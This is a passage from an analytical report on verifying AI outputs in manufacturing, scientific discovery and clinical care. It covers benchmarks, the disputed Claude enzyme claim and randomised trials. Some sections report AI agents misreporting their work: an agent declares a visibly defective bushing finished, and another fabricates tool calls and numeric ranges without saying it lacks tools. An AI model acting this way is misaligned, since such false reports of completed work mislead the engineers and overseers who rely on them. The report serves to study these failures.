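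Even a complete set of measurements cannot resolve an ambiguous request. One task described an L-shaped bracket whose base could be read as 40 mm or 48 mm deep. The grader used one reading, and an engineer who reviewed the parts used the other. This task accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three arrangements. Without it, the counts fall to 16, 2 and 0 in 144 attempts each, so the absolute rates are lower, but measuring first still reduces silent failures.

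Most of the errors were large, such as a missing recess or a wall in the wrong place, so halving every tolerance did not change any verdict. Cutting the tolerances to a quarter of their original values raised the number of silent failures to 33, 17 and 14, so an agent that measures first can still miss a tight tolerance.

In one silent failure, DeepSeek designed a bushing, a sleeve that lines a hole, whose bore stopped after 15 mm instead of running the full 30 mm length. The measurements showed this, and the model's final reply mentioned that the bore was half the required length, but it still declared the part finished, with 60% confidence. Requiring an agent to measure a part does not ensure that it acts on the result, so a separate program should compare the measurements with the specification and block any part that fails.

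### Simulations that run but are physically wrong

Engineers also use simulations to predict how a machine will move. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark in which a language model reads a description of a mechanical system, such as a pendulum, vehicle or robot arm, and writes the simulation code. The researchers compared each simulation with an expert's version to check whether the same bodies and joints were connected, properties such as mass and stiffness matched, and the system moved in the same way.

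Each model attempted 1,000 rigid-body tasks, which covered 50 systems with 20 sets of dimensions and other values for each. The eight best open-weight models produced simulations that ran in 90.1% of tasks on average, but fully correct ones in only 73.0%. In another 17.1% of tasks, the simulation ran but was physically wrong, so an engineer would have seen no error message.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best proprietary model, with 99.7% of its simulations running and 91.4% fully correct. It had fewer crashes and fewer silent errors, in which a simulation runs but is not fully correct, than the eight open-weight models. However, silent errors made up about 97% of its failures, compared with about 63% of theirs. As models stop making obvious mistakes, the absence of an error message is therefore a weaker sign that a simulation is right.

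Some of these errors had no visible effect in the test. Opus's simulations moved like the expert's in 96.1% of tasks, but in nearly 5% of all tasks they did so and still failed because they differed in some other respect. Such a difference may be harmless, or it may matter later. For instance, a wrong resistance to rotation has no effect on a body until something turns it.

Flexible parts were harder because the model had to create the correct shape before assembling the machine. Opus completed 65.4% of these tasks, and the six open-weight models averaged 24.6%. In one task, a table's origin was at the centre of the tabletop, so the model had to raise the table by the leg length plus half the tabletop's thickness. Many models raised it by only the leg length, which left the feet below the floor.

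Gerstmayr and colleagues examined the tasks that the best models had failed and found errors in their own task descriptions and reference simulations. They estimate that, on the rigid-body tasks, the best model exposed about as many human errors as it made itself.

### Metal and plastic printing

Laser powder bed fusion builds metal parts by melting thin layers of powder. If the laser delivers too little energy, the layers do not fuse. Too much energy can leave pores, and droplets called spatter can land on the powder and cause defects in later layers. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 tools that predict these problems in 316L stainless steel from the laser's power and speed. In October 2026 they gave the agent each of 145 requests five times.

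The agent used the tools very reliably. It gave them the intended power and speed in 98.5% of the runs that tested this, and every spatter value the researchers checked in its answers matched the tool's output. All 65 settings it recommended for achievable goals met the stated limits. One of its few mistakes was to read "350 - 100 watts" as a range when the user meant a subtraction.

Another kind of error came from information missing from a tool's output. When a user asked for a setting outside the range covered by the predictions, the tool moved the request to the nearest permitted value and reported the change, but did not give the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the agent made up a range. After the researchers added the range to the output, the agent stated it correctly in all 50 runs.

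The agent was unusable without its tools. Given the same instructions, which told it to use tools for every number, it wrote imitation tool calls in 80% of runs and never reported that it had no access to the tools. Under neutral instructions it stopped imitating tool calls, but 90% of its answers to requests for predictions gave unsupported numbers, verdicts or settings. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani wrote a filter that runs outside the language model. The filter blocked every imitation tool call but caught at most 62% of the unsupported answers given under neutral instructions.

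As in the welding test, the tools' predictions about the metal may be wrong, even if the agent reports them correctly. Their defect predictions agreed with simulated melt tracks 93.4% of the time in cross-validation, but the researchers did not compare them with printed parts. The limit for pores caused by excess energy came from work on a different alloy. Moving that limit within a plausible range changed the share of settings classed as "good" from 6% to 29%, so a setting with that rating may still produce pores.

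Asking for the least possible spatter also led the tools towards settings close to failure. In 12 of 17 searches, the recommended setting melted the metal less than 10 micrometres deeper than the minimum needed to fuse a layer. When the researchers allowed for small variations in the laser and the known errors of the predictions, a typical recommendation had a 72% chance of staying in the good region. Requiring a safety margin raised this chance to 91% but usually increased spatter.

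In *LLM-ADAM*, Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues (2026) checked predictions against printed parts. The task was to read a part's G-code, the list of instructions that controls the printer, and predict before printing whether the part would be good or have one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warping or stringing. The researchers printed and inspected 200 parts in two plastics, PLA and ABS, on two types of desktop printer that lay down melted plastic.

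An earlier benchmark, FDM-Bench, set a similar task. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models, according to *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025). *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the closed models were generally better at finding faults in G-code, while the larger Llama model was at least as good at answering users' questions. Eslaminia's group used FDM-Bench's style of prompt to test three newer models on 40 of their files. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20%, the same as the expected score from guessing among the five possible answers.

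Dividing the work into stages helped much more than improving the prompt. In the LLM-ADAM system, one language model extracts settings such as temperature and speed from the G-code, and another extracts the recommended ranges from the manuals. Ordinary code compares the two, and a third model makes the diagnosis. The best version correctly diagnosed 87.5% of the 200 parts, compared with 59.5% for a single model with a carefully written prompt.

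Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. On the 40 files, the best version recognised only four of the eight good parts. False alarms matter more in a workshop, where most parts are probably good, than in the test, where four fifths were defective. If 950 of 1,000 print files were good and the system flagged half of those along with all 50 bad ones, only 50 of the 525 flagged files would have a real fault, and the system's accuracy would fall to 52.5%. Eslaminia and colleagues consider false alarms the safer kind of error because they only lead to a review, but few people would keep reviewing files carefully if nine in ten warnings were false.

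### Machine code for cutting metal

Milling machines also follow G-code. In early tests, GPT-4 produced correct cutting paths only for simple operations such as drilling, according to *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025). By November 2026 the best agents could plan most of the work for complicated parts. *MillBill* (2026) reports a test on 100 part designs from a public library, with 25 to 179 surfaces each. The specified materials were aluminium alloys, steels, a titanium alloy and the plastic POM. The score is the share of a part's surface that lies within 0.1 mm of the design after simulated cutting.

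| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill, using Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 1.50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 7.9% | 38.99% |

Working alone, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Qwen had to write their own code for the geometry and the cutting paths. In MillBill, the language model chooses operations, tools and cutting speeds, while conventional software calculates every movement. The small model that performed worse on its own than leaving the metal uncut came first when used in MillBill. But the conventional software accounts for most of this result, since it scored 97.0% without any language model.

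The comparison somewhat favours MillBill because it could revise each plan up to twice using the simulator that also produced the final scores, whereas Astra and Opus received no feedback. After a single build, MillBill scored 95.6%, still ahead of Astra. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, Astra scored slightly higher, with 90.2% against 89.3%.

As in the medical tests, a good average can hide a near-total failure on a single task. On one part that needed cutting from several sides, Astra got only 1.1% of the surface right, while Opus got 87.8% and MillBill 94.2%. Astra left extra material over most of that part. Another pass could remove it, but metal cut too deep cannot be put back, so a buyer should look at the two kinds of error separately.

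A small area out of tolerance can be enough to scrap a part, so a score of 97% does not mean that 97% of parts would be acceptable. The score can also be high when an operation has been skipped. MillBill reached 99.92% on one part even though its software had left out the planned milling of the rounded edges.

This test took place entirely in a simulator, which ignores clamps, vibration, tool wear and the bending of the tool, and does not check screw threads. As *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out, a sound cutting path can still cause a collision if someone has changed the clamps or the size of the metal block.

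Software does a similar share of the work in assembly planning. In *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans*, von Arx and Schlafly (2026) report a 35% reduction in simulated assembly time across 136 products of 5 to 30 parts. A physics simulator determines the order of assembly by taking each product apart, while language models mainly write the manual, label the tools and suggest design changes. The time saving is therefore evidence for the simulator and its scoring rule, but little evidence of how well the language models reason.

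### When inspection catches the error

A machinist can measure a hole minutes after drilling it, whereas a doctor may learn that advice was wrong only weeks later, or never, if nobody orders the test that would have shown it. Rodrigues and colleagues accept that ordinary inspection would catch many of the silent failures in their study. Bolt holes in the wrong positions would fail the inspection of the first part made, and a hole that was too shallow would show up during assembly.

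A factory that finds an error after making a part has already paid for the material and machine time. If 4% of the parts that an agent declares finished are wrong, and the errors are independent, a machine with 25 different parts has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong part. Checking the CAD model first is much cheaper, although the agent that measured its work processed about 13 times as much text per attempt as the one that did not.

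Some properties are also hard to measure on a part that the factory wants to sell. Measuring the strength of a weld usually means breaking the weld, so factories infer the condition of the tool and the metal from sensors. For these properties, a factory relies on indirect evidence, much as a hospital does, and its agent can be no more reliable than the classifier it consults.

When a part can be measured, someone has to compare it with the original request. Some factories treat the CAD model as the specification and make parts directly from it. If such a factory received Haiku's plate design, it would drill the holes 5 mm deep, and an inspector who compared the plate with the CAD model would pass it.

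## Laboratory and clinical follow-up of findings made by AI

An inspector can compare a finished part with the original request, but researchers have no known correct answer to compare with a new scientific claim. They can check such a claim in four ways, which take from hours to years.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Coding mistakes, results that depend on arbitrary choices | Flaws in the data |
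| Compare with the literature | Claims that are already known or already refuted | Overlap with unpublished work |
| Repeat in a laboratory | Chance patterns, effects that do not occur | Effects that occur in a dish but not in a body or a factory |
| Test in patients or production | Treatments that do not help, processes that fail at full scale | Rare or late harms |

### Rerunning the analysis

Two analyses of the same measurements can give very different answers. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that looked for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain eye cells swallow waste. The researchers treated such cells with drugs and measured how well the cells swallowed fluorescent beads. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, increased swallowing 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but 1.75-fold in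 a human analysis.

Anyone who analyses such data has to decide which signals come from debris or dead cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that human scientists also make these choices differently. Both analyses found that ripasudil worked, but one found a smaller effect, which would take far more samples to detect reliably in the next experiment.

Errors can also occur before analysis starts. In a case study described by Anthropic, researchers asked several agents, including Claude and GPT, to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the agents used a conventional program that always returns the same records for the same request.

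In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check claims made by the AI system of the same name, built by the company Edison Scientific. The system receives a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and writes reports on what it found. Expert scientists tried to confirm each of 102 statements from three reports with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on.

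| Type of statement | Share that held | Count implied by the share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos did worst on statements interpreting what its results mean. There were only 19 of these statements, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. The company chose the three reports, which it calls representative.

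Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at Kosmos's overall error rate, about five of them would be wrong. Every claim links to its code or paper so that it can be checked. But Mitchener's group say that no automatic method can reliably tell which claims are accurate, new and important, so experts have to do this slowly by hand.

Repeating an analysis cannot confirm a conclusion if the data lack the measurements needed to test it. In one test, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for 15 substances matched those of the human researchers almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), and both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also inferred that the brains were not making more of these building blocks from scratch. The measurements showed how much of each substance was present but not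 how fast it was forming, so repeating the calculation could not confirm this inference.

Rerunning an analysis with the same code and data will reproduce a result even if it arose by chance. Kosmos checked five genes near a DNA variant linked to type 2 diabetes for matches to 12 proteins, using databases of proteins that switch genes on and off. It found one significant match (p = 0.042), between one protein and two of the genes. If the search amounted to 12 independent comparisons, at least one match this strong would appear by chance about 40% of the time. The researchers found separate evidence linking one of the two genes to diabetes, but that evidence does not show whether the matched protein controls the gene.

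Checking a finding against existing data from another laboratory is a stronger test and takes little extra work. Kosmos reported that a group of protective genes becomes less active with age in mouse neurons from a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Mitchener's group saw the same decline, though smaller, in other researchers' mouse data and a comparable trend in human brains, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Kosmos also proposed that the decline causes immune cells to remove the neurons, but measurements of gene activity alone cannot establish this.

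### Comparing with earlier work

A correct finding may not be new. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, for dry macular degeneration on the grounds that they help cells swallow waste. Other scientists had already suggested these drugs for the wet form. Robin had also read a paper showing that its first successful candidate, Y-27632, helped human donor cells that were slow to swallow waste to take in more. Robin's contribution was to connect known facts. *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, in The Scientist, reports that some people called the idea obvious in retrospect. Robin's developers replied that it would have been very hard to reach without their agents, but accepted that it needed further validation.

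Researchers can test a system on old findings if it has no access to them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe such a test of Google's AI co-scientist, which generates hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. Researchers asked the system how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread to so many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not published it. In two days, the system produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. This is good evidence that the system can reach a correct explanation, but weaker evidence that it can find a promising problem, because the researchers chose a question that they knew had an interesting answer.

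### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery made with "only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

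The announced system comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known type of enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that infected bacteria copy the repeats into separate short RNA molecules. Nobody knows what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

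Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". The team had not published its work but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for coding and writing. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, which he says he cannot demonstrate. He thinks it more likely that people and existing knowledge played a larger part in guiding the search than the announcement implied.

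According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. The article also quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, as saying that many researchers knew about these systems.

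Neither Mestre nor Anthropic disputes that the repeats exist. If Mestre is right, the finding is true but not new, though even a perfect literature search would have missed his team's work because it was unpublished. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether Claude reached the finding independently. Two groups that found the pattern separately would confirm each other, but if information passed from one to the other, there was only one discovery. Similarly, agreement between two language models is weaker evidence when they share mistakes.

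*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that the agents' transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats directly in the DNA. It also traces this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. Claude could evidently see the pattern for itself, but the transcripts cannot rule out an earlier influence, because the medical tests showed that models often leave out what affected their answers. An outsider could investigate further by comparing the Copenhagen team's dated drafts with the announcement and checking whether any of that material was in Claude's training data.

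According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but the researchers directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Some biologists also objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

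### Testing proposals in the laboratory

Researchers have tested several of the AI co-scientist's proposals in the laboratory. The system ranked existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and oncologists chose five of the top 30 to test on cancer cells. In a second round, the system was limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and experts picked three. It also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and researchers tested drugs against three of these targets on small lab-grown models of liver tissue.

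| Proposals | Tested | Had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, first round | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Liver-fibrosis targets | 3 | 2 |

These results are encouraging, but there are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. One success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1% and 91%. Experts also chose which proposals to test, so the results measure the system and the experts together.

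The results for KIRA6, the one successful drug without earlier evidence, show how much a drug's measured effect can depend on the choice of cells. The table gives the concentration needed to halve growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| Leukaemia line KG-1a | 10 |
| Leukaemia line NOMO-1 | 144 |
| Non-leukaemia control line TK6 | 180 |
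| Leukaemia line HL-60 | 870 |
| Leukaemia line MOLM-13 | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. However, KIRA6 was less toxic to two of the four leukaemia lines than to the control cells. The drug may therefore suit one subtype of the disease, but it would have appeared to fail if tested only on MOLM-13.

Success in a dish is also weak evidence that a drug will help patients. Binimetinib was among the most potent of the first five drugs, but it had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial when given alone to heavily treated patients with one genetic type of leukaemia. That trial did not test the co-scientist's suggestion of using the drug earlier in treatment, which needs its own trial.

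Researchers tested Robin's proposals in two rounds. They first tested the top five of its 30 candidates. Y-27632 worked, so Robin suggested more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of those. Ripasudil did best. The two drugs belong to the same class, so their successes are not independent. Robin had recommended testing with fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they had them available, so the cells swallowed a substitute for the waste that builds up in the eye.

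The papers on Robin and the co-scientist both appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Robin team had by then added tests on cells taken directly from human tissue. According to Nature Asia, Robin's suggested treatments need further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

Laboratory results can also be misinterpreted. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley announced that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, and that all 41 were new. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2024, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were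 probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed a regular arrangement. The robots had made real materials, but the software had misidentified many of them. The re-examination that found these errors cost much less than the original experiment.

### From a chosen target to patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One of Insilico Medicine's AI programs picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and another designed the molecule that blocks it. Trials of the drug therefore test both whether blocking TNIK helps patients and whether this molecule does so safely.

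The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to MedPath. It randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dose schedules, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which treatment. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Over 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6), AJMC reports.

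The difference is 118.7 ml. A rough margin of error comes from combining the margins of the two groups:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml.

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about −11 to 249 ml. A real benefit is the more likely explanation, but the trial does not quite rule out no benefit. Each group had only about 18 patients, and Insilico Medicine (2026) highlights one of the three dose schedules. Picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment.

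In China, Insilico Medicine skipped Phase 2b, which usually tests doses in more patients, and went straight to Phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company announced the start of the Phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. It has over four times as many patients as the earlier 12-week trial and will last over four times as long, so it should give a much clearer answer about lung capacity and may reveal side effects that the shorter trial could not. If the drug fails, the target, the molecule or the dose may be the reason, so the failure alone would not show which of the AI programs was wrong.

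The manufacturing equivalent of a clinical trial is to change the process and see whether the product improves. Kosmos analysed sensor records from the making of perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon, and found that cells made with more solvent vapour in the air produced less current. This agreed with earlier work by human researchers. But records alone cannot show whether the vapour caused the loss or merely accompanied another fault. A factory could find out by varying the amount of vapour while keeping everything else the same.

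### Successes without a count of failures

Even if rentosertib works, one success says little about how often AI proposals are right. Suppose one system is right 5% of the time and another 50%, and each makes 20 proposals. The better system is almost certain to produce at least one success. The worse one will do so with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

An announcement of a success, with no other details, is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to come from the better system. If each system made 100 proposals, both would almost certainly have a success to announce. Under the base-rate calculation, how far to trust the next claim depends on the share of true claims among all those proposed.

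Companies naturally announce their best results. Anthropic's agents narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20 reports, and the September announcement was about one system. This is a sensible way to search for something interesting, but readers cannot tell how many of the other reports described real, previously unknown systems. Gottweis and colleagues reported more fully, naming the leukaemia drugs that had little or no effect.

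Protein design has made it easier to count failures, because a laboratory can test many designs in the same way. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* described a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview of the Mythos model designed small proteins to attach to chosen targets. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Anthropic says that 10% to 15% of designs typically succeed in this field, so a list of successes alone would mislead. One of the firms, Adaptyv Bio, reports that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many of the tasks. Adaptyv Bio and Anthropic released the designs and experimental data, so other scientists can calculate the success rates themselves. A protein that attaches to its target still needs much more work to become a drug. The tests of broader biological ideas from Robin and the co-scientist covered fewer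 than 20 proposals each.

Defenders of AI research can fairly reply that human scientists report selectively too. In 2012, scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. They did not publish their data or the full list of studies, so their result was also hard to check. AI claims should therefore be compared with the actual record of human research, not with an ideal in which every published finding is true.

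A human team may explore a few dozen ideas before publishing one, whereas agents can explore thousands in a day, so many more chance patterns can look like discoveries. But software can also record every idea an agent drops, which few human laboratories do. A company could publish its ranked list of candidates before the experiments begin, state who will choose which ones to test and by what rule, and then report every result. This would cost little compared with the experiments, and it would let readers calculate a success rate, which they can't do when only successes are reported.

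## Randomised trials with clinicians, patients and other users

AI advice usually reaches a patient through someone who can follow, change or ignore it. People who consult a chatbot about their own health also decide what to tell it and what to do afterwards. A test of the model alone omits these decisions. A trial can measure the person and the AI together by giving some people the tool, letting others carry on as usual, and comparing the results.

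Researchers should assign an AI tool at random. If doctors chose for themselves, the more careful ones might pick the tool, and their patients might do better simply because their doctors were careful. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the tool, even in ways that nobody measured. Researchers still have to choose which outcomes to compare, and studies of medical AI can seem to disagree because some count errors in records and others measure what happens to patients.

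### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). Their trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there.

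The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to use the same electronic records without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who switched back and forth would carry over what the tool had taught them. AI Consult sent the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer was free to ignore.

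The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

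The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The raw figures slightly favour ordinary care, but the main analysis, which adjusts for clinic and officer, slightly favours the tool, with the odds of failure an estimated 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The reversal probably occurred because the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result is the better guide. It amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so it does not establish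 a benefit.

The tool did improve the records. The panel rated 2,000 visits, and with AI the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. But the tool did not measurably improve the choice of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the care of patients with high blood pressure or malnutrition.

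Officers also made limited use of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of the cases, the panel thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was not justified.

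### What the trial could have missed

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit would have needed many more patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates, and the 1.5 is the trial's allowance for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. A fall from 2% to 1% needs about 3,500 patients per group, which the trial comfortably exceeded. A fall from 2% to 1.6% needs about 26,000. The trial could therefore easily have missed a tool that prevented a fifth of treatment failures, which would be a worthwhile gain for four cents a patient.

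The trial could also have missed a rare harm. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Even if they would have recognised every harm it caused, by the rule of three, finding none in 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate of about one in 1,600.

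The paper's abstract calls the assistance safe, but its discussion warns against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital stays might take more than 100,000 patients.

### Fewer errors but no clear gain for patients

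An earlier study in the same network looks much more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which then also used GPT-4o. Independent physicians read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Staff of Penda Health and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, did most of the work.

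Although their headline results differ, both studies found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records but no significant difference in how patients fared. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

A large fall in errors can produce a very small change in outcomes because most errors in primary care do little harm within two weeks. Korom's group report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%. But many patients in the later trial had infections that clear up whether or not the officer diagnoses them correctly, and treatment failed for only about 2% of patients.

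If diagnostic errors caused half of all treatment failures, preventing 16% of the errors would prevent 8% of the failures and lower the failure rate from 2% to 1.84%. By the same formula, a trial would need about 350,000 patients to detect that difference. The Kenyan trial would therefore probably have missed the effect on treatment failures even if the 16% reduction in errors was real.

The 16% may also overstate the improvement in care, because the reviewers saw only the records and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. If clinicians in both groups asked about a cough but only those prompted by AI Consult wrote it down, the AI Consult group would appear to have made fewer errors. The benefit was larger when language models graded the same visits. GPT-4.1's grades, for example, showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. AI graders may use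 the same criteria as the assisting model for what a good record contains.

Learning may have narrowed the gap in the later trial too. Penda's clinicians had had access to an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024 and used it in about 60% of visits. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged. If officers in the trial's comparison group had already learned from the tool, the trial measured only its further effect.

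### Checking plans against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The study covered 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker interviewed each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

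The study randomised only the order in which a physician read two plans for each patient, one from before the feedback and one from after it. It did not randomly assign patients or health workers to AI. Comparing the two plans is a sensitive way to measure what the feedback changed, because both involve the same patient and health worker. It cannot show how the feedback affected patients, since the physicians provided all the treatment. Because of a software error, physicians saw the plans in a fixed order until late February, so the analysis of their ratings uses only the 491 later visits.

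The health workers said the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this share by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose by about a quarter.

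Laboratory tests gave an independent check for three conditions. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, but only one of each was positive. For malaria, they dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the last case, the model's feedback was to make sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

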